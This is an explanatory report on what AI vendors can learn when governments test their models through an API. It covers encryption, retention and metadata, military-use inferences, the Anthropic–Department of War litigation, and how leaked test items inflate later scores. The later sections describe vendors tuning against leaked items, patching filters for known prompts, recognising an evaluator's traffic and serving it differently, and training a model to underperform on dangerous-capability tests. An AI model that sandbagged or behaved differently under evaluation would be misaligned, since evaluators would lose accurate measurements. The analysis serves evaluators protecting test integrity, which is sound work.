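# What AI Vendors Can See When Governments Test Their Models Through an API

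## How a test query reaches the vendor

Governments test commercial AI models to find out what the models can do, how they fail, and whether they would help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. In most of these tests, the model stays on servers run or controlled by the vendor, the company that developed it. A cloud company that only runs the model for customers is a host, not a vendor. The evaluator, which is the government body running the test or its contractor, sends questions to the servers over the internet and reads the answers. It does this through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to a model on someone else's machines.

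Testing a model through an API is quick to set up, and the evaluator needs no special hardware. But the vendor's machines must receive every question to answer it, so the vendor can learn the test and may be able to work out what the government wants the model for.

### Who tests, and with what access

The best-documented tests come from two civilian institutes. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its assessments as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the summer of 2026. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its current mandate, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and coordinates with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026,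 some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Its agreements with those companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has been building its testing team since November 2023. In 2026 it tested closed models including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Military test offices are a third kind of evaluator, with the narrower task of judging whether a model is fit for a particular job in the armed forces. They publish much less about how they access the models, but when they use an API, their queries take the same route as anyone else's.

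A government could test a model without going through the vendor's API if it had a copy of the weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. But a vendor has reason to be careful about lending them. The weights are its main asset, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the vendor. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes closed-weight models as "accessible only through developer-controlled interfaces" and reports that the most capable models in its cyber tests have consistently been closed-weight. It also points out that a public release is irreversible, since anyone can then remove the safeguards and pass copies on. Lending weights to a government is a much smaller step than publishing them, but a leak would have the same result.

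Evaluators who want to test the strongest models therefore mostly get black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. This is also true well outside government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that deeper access usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

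Government evaluators often get something better than the public product. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI asked for a version of the model without its trained-in refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and an API through which it could train the model further. All of this still happens on someone else's servers. The evaluator also probably can't pass for an ordinary customer, because the vendor has to know which account should get the special version.

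### One test item, step by step

A test item is one question and its scoring rule. In an invented example, the model receives a short sensor log from a drone that has lost its satellite navigation signal over a port, and must identify the type of jammer responsible and its approximate location. An answer earns one point for the correct type and one for a location within 500 metres.

A testing program on the evaluator's own machine puts the question into a request, along with the name of the model, some settings and a secret key that identifies the account. Both institutes use Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI wrote, for this. The scoring rule can stay on the evaluator's machine, but it does not always. AISI uses language models to grade open-ended answers against rubrics written by experts, and if the grading model is also accessed through a vendor's API, that vendor receives the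 rubric too.

The program encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in a web address, before sending it. A network operator along the way can see where the request is going, when, and about how big it is, but cannot read the words in it.

A machine on the serving side decrypts the request, and that machine does not have to belong to the vendor. For example, OpenAI uses a service of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, so that requests to its American and European regional addresses are decrypted within the chosen region. The first computer outside the evaluator's control to hold the jammer question as readable text may therefore belong to a subcontractor, or to a cloud company if the evaluator buys access through one.

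Next, the serving software splits the text into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of one, and loads them into the memory of the processors that run the model. Anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn the tokens back into text. The question must be in this usable form for the model to process it, so on an ordinary server anyone with enough rights over the machine could in principle copy it from memory. Secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of the computer, are meant to prevent this. After the computation, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on the local machine for up to 24 hours, which saves work when another request begins with the same text.

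Safety classifiers, which are programs and often smaller models, also score prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Depending on the vendor, they may run before, while or after the model answers. A high score can block the answer or mark the exchange for closer review. The jammer question could score high or low, because it reads like both an engineering exercise and a request for help with electronic warfare. The score becomes metadata, a fact about the request separate from its text, and OpenAI says its monitoring logs may contain such scores. Scoring may continue even if a vendor agrees to switch off its safeguards, because the vendor can disable the blocking and leave the classifiers running.

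The model writes its answer, the server encrypts it, and the evaluator's program decrypts and scores it. The vendor's side has held both the question and the answer, so a competent engineer could judge how well the model did without seeing the scoring rule.

The vendor then discards the exchange or stores it. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, and these may include prompts and responses. It also stores what it calls application state, the data that some features need to work. How much application state it stores depends a good deal on which feature the evaluator uses. A single question to the basic chat service leaves little, but a test set that the evaluator uploads as a file stays until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the evaluator has set.

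The serving side can read a test query even when the encryption works as intended. TLS protects a message from everyone between the two ends of the connection, and the serving side is one of those ends. Vendors also advertise encryption of stored data, which protects the data if someone steals the disk. Whether it also keeps out the vendor's own staff depends on who holds the keys.

### Six things a vendor can do with a test item

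Discussions of "data use" tend to run together several activities that can occur separately.

| Activity | What happens to the test item |
|---|---|
| Processing | Software decrypts the item, holds it in memory and computes an answer |
| Retaining | A copy of the item or the answer stays behind after the answer has gone out |
| Automated review | A program scores the item or the answer for signs of misuse |
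| Human review | A person working for the vendor reads it |
| Training on the content | The vendor adds it to the data from which a model learns |
| Tuning against the test | The vendor changes the model or its filters to do better on the test, with or without the exact item |

A vendor must process a query to answer it, but it can combine storage, automated monitoring, human review and training in almost any way. OpenAI says it doesn't train on content from its basic chat service but keeps it for 30 days to monitor for abuse. Under Private Retention, it keeps customers' content but bars people from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI promises not to store the content but still monitors it automatically. Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep and read the content that its classifiers flag, without changing how it retains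 the rest.

Suppose a vendor has promised only not to train on what customers send. An evaluator sends forty questions like the one about the jammer. A classifier flags several of them and the log stores them. An analyst reads the flagged questions to judge whether the account is misusing the service, concludes that it belongs to a defence tester, and mentions the subject to a colleague who works on the next model. The colleague orders a few thousand new practice problems on radio interference, none of them copied from the log. The next model does better on the forty questions, and the evaluator cannot tell how much of the gain comes from a better model and how much from preparation for the test. The vendor has kept its promise because nobody trained on the content, but it has done the other five things in the table.

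OpenAI's wording is somewhat broader than this, since it promises not to use API data "to train or improve" its models without the customer's consent. It is debatable whether "improve" would cover a colleague who has only heard what the topic was, since the data itself was not in the new training set.

Tuning is also awkward because evaluators sometimes want it. AISI says one benefit of outside testing is that a developer can strengthen its safeguards after learning which attacks got through. If the aim is a safer model, the evaluator wants the vendor to study the failed items and fix the problems, but this spoils the items for anyone who meant to measure with them again. AISI seems to have wanted both stronger safeguards and tests that stayed valid. It asked for "non-logging guarantees" to protect the integrity of its tests, and in the same passage said it needed to work out with companies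 how much to share without giving away its full method.

### When the evaluator runs the model itself

A test query to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, need not reach the vendor at all. CAISI's work on Chinese models is the clearest case. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It sent nothing to the API of Z.ai, the Beijing company that developed the model, or to other companies that host it. A jammer question put to GLM-5.2 this way would go through nearly all the same steps, including decryption and storage as plain text in memory, but on machines that CAISI controls. Z.ai would not learn of the test until the results came out.

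The assessment allows a comparison because CAISI also tested American models, and it reached those from OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud-based API services. One of its benchmarks, PortBench, is non-public. A model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and its score depends on hidden test cases. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. CAISI kept the tasks on its own servers when it tested GLM-5.2, but sent them out through an API for the other two. All three models have now received the tasks, so PortBench is no longer a held-out set (one whose items have never gone to the vendor's model) for any of them. But the test gave Z.ai no chance to see the tasks, while whoever served the two American models received them in full.

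CAISI seems to have worked this way for some time. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) also hosted the model itself, on cloud processors, and used PortBench. The evidence for 2025 is thinner. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The report that the DeepSeek weights ran locally comes from the trade press, in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

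Self-hosting has drawbacks. "Own cloud-based servers" suggests hardware in a cloud company's building, so that company may still be involved even when the vendor isn't. The evaluator also has to configure the model properly. CAISI checked its GLM-5.2 setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. The evaluator also tests the model without any filters the vendor adds to its public service, and CAISI warns that tests through the API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The biggest limitation is the choice of models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so an evaluator who needs to know about the strongest systems still has to send questions to a vendor.

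Timing can limit a test even when the vendor plans to release the model's weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27. The two institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before that deadline. They ran only "a selective set" of their cyber evaluations, citing the model's hosting setup. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability rested on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. They may have withheld private test items from a server they did not control, or the server may have been too slow or too limited for the full set; their explanation is consistent with either. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot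 has since released the weights. Moonshot gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty H200 processors, one of the types that CAISI used for GLM-5.2.

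## Listing what the queries disclose, including military uses

An evaluator that must send questions to a vendor can still choose which ones to send. To choose well, it needs a list of everything the vendor will receive.

The list should come from the requests themselves, because the testing program adds standing instructions, attachments, tool descriptions and the history of earlier steps to the questions in the test plan. A short trial run with logging on, against a model on the evaluator's own machines, captures the full text of every outgoing request. From that log, the evaluator can record who would receive each kind of content, how long they might keep it, and what a stranger could learn from it.

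In a hypothetical case, an army wants software to help the staff officers who plan troop movements. Its test office has written 600 prompts to compare two models from the same vendor, a large one and a cheaper one. Every prompt is unclassified. The places and units are fictional, and the technical details come from published manuals.

### What each request carries

Queries most obviously disclose the question text, which a reviewer will check for secrets such as real unit names or coordinates. The format of a question also discloses information about its writer. For example, a prompt that asks for a road-march table in one army's layout, with that army's abbreviations, reveals the writer's profession and probably their country, even if every town in it is imaginary.

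System instructions are the standing text that a program sends ahead of every question to set the model's role. They can reveal more than the questions do because they describe the finished product. Even an ordinary instruction such as "You support the planning section of a division headquarters" reveals who will use the software and at what level of command. The vendor receives it 1,200 times, once per prompt for each of the two models, and can link another account to the same project if the same wording appears there.

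Some of the prompts include a reference document, such as a bridging manual, because the army wants to know whether the model can use one. The manual may be public, but the choice of manual still suggests which equipment the planners expect to have. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store prompts and answers after processing, can cover a PDF sent inside a request but not a file uploaded to the separate file service. The API doesn't block the upload, so a tester may not notice that the arrangement doesn't cover that document.

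Many tests also give the model tools, which are programs it can ask to run, such as a route calculator or a database search. When a tool runs on the army's own computer, the testing program sends the result to the model in the next request, so the vendor receives it too. The vendor might get forty database rows when the question needed two, or an error message containing a server name or software version that nobody considered part of the test. If the model fetches a web page, the site's publisher may also keep a record of the request.

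The vendor also receives the tool descriptions and any schema, which is a formal list of the fields an answer must contain. Vendors may protect a schema less than a prompt. For this reason, Anthropic warns health-care customers to keep patient data out of schemas. OpenAI classes schemas as "system data", along with billing information and usage statistics, so its promise to store customer content in a chosen region does not cover them. For the planning assistant, a schema with fields called bridge_load_class, ferry_cycle_minutes and fuel_days_remaining would disclose almost as much as a product specification.

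Agent tests disclose the most per task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools. Usually the server processes each request without access to earlier ones, so the testing program resends the whole history each time. If a task takes 40 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the last request holds about 20,000 tokens and the vendor has received about 410,000 in total. Anyone who obtains that last request has the goal, the plan, the failed attempts and nearly every tool output.

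When one of the vendor's own models grades the answers, each grading request contains the question, the answer and the rubric, making it the most complete single record of a test item. Suppose an army's rubric fails any plan that leaves less than two hours between waves of vehicles at a crossing. The vendor can then see what the army considers safe practice, even though no question mentions the two-hour minimum. The vendor can also see from the grade how well its model met the army's standard. Using another company's model as the grader keeps the rubric from the first vendor, but the second company then receives the question, answer and rubric.

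Convenience features can leave this material with the vendor for longer than the evaluator expects. Batch processing, for example, lets a customer submit many prompts as one job. The vendor then holds all 600 prompts together and in order, so it doesn't have to work out which requests belong to the same test.

| Content | How long OpenAI keeps it | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded reference file | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | Until the customer deletes it or it expires |
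| Batch of prompts | Until the customer deletes it | 29 days |
| Transcript of an agent that the vendor hosts | Until the customer deletes it | Until the customer deletes it |
| Answer schema | No stated period | Up to 24 hours after its last use |

The entry for Anthropic's hosted agents applies even if the tools run on the customer's own machines. OpenAI also offers a hosted evaluation service, which keeps what evaluators store there until they delete it.

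### What remains when the text is gone

Metadata is easy to leave off the list because vendors' promises are mostly about prompts and answers. OpenAI's category of system data includes account details, profiles of the people who use the service directly, analytics and support requests. Support requests deserve a separate entry because a tester who asks why the model keeps refusing questions about minefields has disclosed the subject of the test, however the vendor handles the prompts.

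Some metadata is computed from the text of the prompts. One Anthropic feature, which helps customers find out why a cached prompt was not reused, briefly keeps hashes and estimated token counts even under zero data retention. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can read the text directly from the hash, but the same text always produces the same hash, so a vendor can use it to recognize a known prompt that is sent again. A safety classifier's score is less specific, but a high score in a category such as weapons indicates the subject. Anthropic may also keep flagged text for up to two years.

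Suppose the vendor has deleted every prompt from the planning test and has only a billing ledger with the time, account, model and number of tokens for each request. The account's payment details point to a test office, or to a contractor known for defence work. Requests stop at 17:00 in one time zone. Two models each receive 600 requests in the same week, with nearly the same input lengths in the same order, so someone is comparing them on a fixed test. Six months later, the same pattern of lengths appears in requests to a newer model.

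The vendor's sales staff could learn from this ledger that a defence customer was choosing between two products, and roughly when it would decide. Nobody could tell from it that the test was about moving troops.

### How harmless items add up

Someone who reads the prompts one at a time will miss what they reveal together. Suppose an analyst at the vendor puts the odds at 1 to 1,000 that an account belongs to an army testing a planner for river crossings. Each clue in the log is three times as likely to appear if the suspicion is right as if it is wrong. One clue raises the odds to only 3 to 1,000, but seven raise them to about 2.2 to 1, and ten to about 59 to 1.

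That arithmetic holds only if the clues are independent, and prompts that the same three officers wrote from the same template are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. The analyst could still become fairly confident even if every prompt would have passed review.

The share of test prompts on each topic points to the planned use. Recurring weights, speeds and ranges can identify a system that no prompt names. Assumptions in the prompts, such as how far apart vehicles travel, reveal doctrine, an army's settled way of operating. An unusual number of prompts on one task may indicate a capability gap, meaning that the test office's planners are bad at that task or short of people to do it. A deadline inside a prompt can reveal a procurement date, as can the timing of the runs, for example a last comparison three weeks before the budget year ends.

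Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classified national security information, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not. That association or relationship must also meet the order's normal standards for classification. Among other things, these standards require that the information concern a listed subject, such as military plans, weapons systems or operations. An official with classification authority must also expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

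The rule allows, but does not require, a compilation to be classified if it reveals a connection that no single prompt reveals. A set of 600 related prompts does not qualify on size alone. The reviewing official needs to see the whole set, including its system instructions, schemas and expected metadata, before the test runs, because afterwards the compilation will already be on a commercial server.

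Even a careful official may see less than the vendor does, because the vendor's logs could also contain last year's test from the same office or another office's questions about the same bridging equipment.

### Reading 10, 100 or all 600 prompts

In the army's test, 240 of the 600 prompts are about movement, 150 about supply, 90 about drafting orders, 70 about terrain and weather, and 50 about cooperation with an allied army. Of the movement prompts, 96 are about river crossings. We assume the test office has kept the system instructions bland, since mentioning a division headquarters would reveal who the user is in the first request.

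A reader who sees ten prompts at random will find about four on movement, two or three on supply and a few on other subjects. To that reader, someone with staff training seems to be asking about military planning. The prompts could come from an army, a staff college, a defence contractor or a war-game designer. One or two will probably mention a river, which is too few to infer much from.

With 100 prompts, the reader can estimate proportions. About 16 will involve river crossings. That number could easily be 10 or 22 by chance, but even 10 is a lot for such a specialised task. The bridge loads cluster around the weight of a main battle tank, and about eight prompts ask for supply requests in an ally's format. Most plausibly, an army with heavy armour is now testing a planning assistant and expects to cross rivers alongside that ally. The war-game designer is now an unlikely author, since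 a game would rarely need an ally's supply forms.

The full log includes rare prompts that a sample could miss. Suppose three of the 600 prompts mention an exercise next May at which officers will use the assistant for the first time. A random sample of ten prompts would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of the three, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 42% chance.

That reader can also see that the log has nothing on artillery or air defence, which means either the assistant is not meant for those subjects or the army tests them elsewhere. Sixty of the river prompts are variations on the problem of how many vehicles a ferry can carry across in a night. The vendor can check how often its models got this wrong and could prepare its next model for it, which would distort later scores. A reader of the whole log could reasonably conclude that this army has trouble planning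 ferry crossings, wants software to help with them by May, and will soon choose between these two models.

Some of these inferences could be wrong. The test office may have written so many ferry problems only because an engineer officer had a free month. The prompts don't give the river's real name, although its width, current and flood season might match only one river in the region. The army could also make such inferences harder by using substitute tasks, but the test would then be less realistic. Still, anyone with access to the log could have a language model summarise all 600 prompts in a few minutes.

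### What vendors have known about military use

Much of the public evidence on what vendors can see comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on its model, Claude, which barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The court papers describe in some detail what Anthropic could access once Claude was running in military systems, because that was part of the dispute.

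The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts. The Department uses Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. A monitoring program on those platforms records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's limits on military use are purely contractual, because the company cannot enforce them technically or directly see what the Department does with the model.

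Unlike Claude Gov, commercial Claude has safeguards that detect activity in real time and sometimes intervene. An evaluator who tests through the ordinary API therefore can't rely on the court's description of Claude Gov.

Most of the record concerns operational use, but one passage in the order is about testing. Before the Department approves a new Claude model, Department staff and outside cloud providers run security tests and evaluations. They use prompts that imitate real applications and compare the answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work, but it responds to the Department's feedback and requests, and feedback can disclose part of a test. If the Department complained that the model misreads fuel tables, Anthropic would learn what was tested and where the model failed, even if no prompts left the network.

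These findings rest on Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut. They are a fair guide to what the two parties accepted about the system, but weaker evidence than an independent inspection would provide. Anthropic took the same position in the appeals court. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports a filing in which the company said it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, and that the Pentagon could test them before deployment.

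The government was more worried about interference than about Anthropic reading its prompts. In a March 2026 memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during operations. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports that the Pentagon warned in a court filing that month of the company's access to "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access by August and relied mainly on a lack of trust. The court ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims.

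A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports how the majority answered the argument that Anthropic has no back door. The majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought that the law covered only intentionally subversive acts, and so did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s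 Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

The majority's point about new versions also matters for testing. A vendor that sees no prompts still builds the next model, and anything it hears about the last one can influence how it builds that model.

A vendor can learn a good deal about military uses from people. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic asked afterwards whether its software had been involved. A Pentagon official told Fox News that an Anthropic executive had asked an executive at Palantir, the software contractor that worked with Anthropic on Pentagon business, and that Palantir had alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic said that it had not discussed specific operations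 with the Pentagon and that its talks with partners were limited to routine technical matters.

If the officials are right, Anthropic had to ask a contractor how its model had been used, which fits the later finding that the company could not see the prompts. The episode involved an operation, not a test, but test offices also employ contractors who talk to vendors, so the inventory should list what those contractors know.

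Vendors can also learn about government uses through contract terms. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Department call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Even if Anthropic sought only to enforce those policies, a customer who needs permission for a particular use has to describe that use.

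Negotiating general permissions discloses less, but the vendor still learns the broad categories of use, even without access to prompts. By January 2026, the military version of Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, publicly listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among the military's uses of Claude.

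OpenAI chose almost the opposite arrangement for its classified work. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes models that run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that OpenAI operates. The company says it can "independently verify" that the Department does not cross OpenAI's red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It will do this partly by running and updating classifiers, with security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI presents this as stronger protection than usage policies alone. Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published and the district court cited.

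A company cannot verify how a customer uses its model without receiving some information about that use. OpenAI's account is about operations and does not mention test queries, whether staff read prompts, or whether classifier results leave the classified network. OpenAI says the cleared researchers will "help improve systems over time", so the people who learn what the Department is testing may also work on the next model. Until the contract settles these points, an evaluator who tests on that deployment should list the classifier results and the cleared staff in its inventory.

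## Estimating how exposure distorts later test results

An evaluator that has listed what the vendor received can estimate how far to trust the next round of scores. Suppose the army from the planning example returns a year later to test the same vendor's new model. The vendor may still have all 600 prompts from the first test. The test office would like to reuse some of them because good prompts take officers weeks to write and old ones allow a comparison with last year's results.

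A logged prompt can change a later score only if some person or process carries it, or knowledge of it, into the new model or the software around it. This could happen in five main ways, which differ a good deal in how much the vendor has to keep.

| Route | What the vendor must keep or know | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental inclusion in training data | The item's text, in a store that feeds training | Vendors have found public test items in their training data; no documented case began in an API log |
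| Deliberate training on the items | The text, plus answers that the vendor can produce itself | Works in experiments; no documented case with a government's test |
| Training on similar items | The topic and format, which one employee can remember | Works in experiments; researchers suspect it on a public leaderboard |
| Patching filters for the known prompts | The prompts that got past the filters | Some filters do much worse on new prompts, for reasons nobody has pinned down |
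| Recognising the evaluator's traffic and serving it differently | The account, or a code computed from earlier prompts | Researchers have analysed it as a threat but have not observed it |

### The arithmetic of a leak

Call f the share of the new test's items that leaked into training or tuning, p the score the model would get without any leak, and q its score on the leaked items. The model scores q on a share f of the test and p on the rest, which gives fq + (1 − f)p. Subtracting p leaves the part that comes from the leak:

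inflation = f(q − p)

Suppose the army keeps 180 old prompts and writes 420 new ones. If all 180 leaked, f is 0.3. A model with a true score of 60% that scores 95% on the leaked prompts gains 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points, so the army would measure 70.5% instead of 60%.

Since q cannot exceed 100%, the inflation cannot exceed f(1 − p), which is 12 points here. A model whose true score is 95% could gain at most 1.5 points from the same leak. Leaks can therefore inflate scores most on tests where current models score low, which are usually the tests an evaluator most wants to keep using.

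A leak can also distort a comparison between two models. Without a leak, the vendor's large model might score 70% and its cheap one 60%. If 30% of the prompts leaked and both models scored 95% on those, the army would see 77.5% and 70.5%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 7, making the cheap model look like better value than it is.

Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack, and a vendor may prefer a low score on these. Brundage and colleagues include deliberate underperformance, meant to keep a model below a safety threshold, among the behaviours that can undermine an evaluation. In the formula, this makes q lower than p. If the vendor had trained the model to fail the leaked items, so that q was 20%, the inflation would be 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.60), or minus 12 points.

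The formula assumes that the leaked items are about as hard as the others and that the leak does not change the score on the other items. If the leak also raises the score on unleaked items from p to r, the second assumption fails, and the evaluator has to add (1 − f)(r − p) to the formula's result. With r at 65%, the army's new prompts would add 3.5 points, for a total of 14.

In practice, the evaluator knows only that f is at most the share of items it has sent before. It can estimate p with new items, subject to a problem discussed below. It has to take q from research on how leaked items affect models.

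### Test items in the training data

The largest count of test items sent to a vendor is now dated. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) collected 255 papers from roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release and judged 212 of them relevant. In 90 of the relevant papers, researchers had used the ChatGPT website to test OpenAI's models, exposing about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

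The website matters because OpenAI's policy at the time let the company train on what people typed there, but not on what they sent through the API. Balloccu and colleagues therefore left out API queries, so their figure does not apply to a government that tests through an API now. The figure also counts samples that OpenAI could have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows how many it used. Some of the counts are rough, because the team assumed that a paper had used an entire split of the dataset if it gave no sample size and its authors did not reply to a query.

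Their argument about filtering still applies to any logs that vendors do use for training. Researchers add instructions around test items and sometimes reword or shorten the items, so a vendor trying to remove them from its logs would have trouble finding them all.

Vendors have struggled to keep even public tests out of their training data. Anthropic ran three filters over the training data for Claude Opus 4.5. One looked for exact matches of questions with their answers, another for long stretches of overlapping text, and the third for canaries, which are unique strings that some test developers embed in their tests. Reworded questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still got through, along with solutions. In one transcript, the model had to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction. It got the fraction wrong, and its own figures add up to 60,671, but it gave the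 correct answer, 237.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for the same problem in a public set of 500 programming tasks. GPT-5 spent 15 turns per task trying to extract details from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem statement. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve a task if they had seen it in training, because some tasks have hidden checks for details the problem statement leaves out.

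OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and has since examined that one too. It reports that by then, frontier models' scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Real progress or contamination could explain a rise like that, and it isn't possible to tell them apart from the score alone.

Olmo 3 allows a rough estimate of the effect because its developers published the training data. They evaluated the model on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, and *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the data for the last training stage. During that stage the model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. If these copies caused the whole rise, then f(q − p) was 4.5 points with f at 0.495, so q − p was about 9 points. That is much less than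 the 35 points in the army example, and it is probably an overestimate, since the last stage must have taught the model other things as well.

The effect also depends on how often the test items appear in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none, but scores jumped at around 100 copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

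The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the biggest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so one hundred copies made up a large share of its training data, about 2%. The army's 600 prompts, at 500 tokens each, come to 300,000 tokens. A single stray copy would be 0.000003% of a training set of ten trillion tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text reduced the effect.

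So a single accidental copy in the main training data would probably not raise the army's scores noticeably. This conclusion is tentative because Kimi K3 is about 8,000 times larger than the biggest model in the experiment, and the effect grew with size. The later stages of training are a bigger worry because they use far less data, so the same 600 prompts would make up a much larger share of it. The ZebraLogic puzzles turned up in one of those later stages.

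Deliberate training would resemble the high-dose end of the experiment, because a vendor that wanted a better score could repeat the items as often as it liked. Its engineers or a stronger model could supply the answers. But the gain would be fragile, since even the most heavily contaminated models fell to the level of clean ones when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

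### Practice items that resemble the test

A gain that persists when the questions are reworded is more likely to come from practice on many similar items. This route also requires the least from the vendor, because one employee's memory of the topic is enough, as in the jammer example.

The best-known evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies whose models take part receive many of the questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure how much such data helps, they fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples taken from the Arena. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard,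 a set of 500 difficult Arena questions.

| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. They may be partly right, but MMLU does not measure how well a model answers open questions, so it would not show a real improvement in that skill. A conversation test from another source would have been stronger evidence. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

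Verbatim repetition probably accounts for only a small part of the distortion. Of the Arena questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches. Singh and colleagues add that a vendor can benefit from Arena questions without training on them. It can use them to decide how much mathematics or code to put in the training data, or have a model write synthetic questions in the same style.

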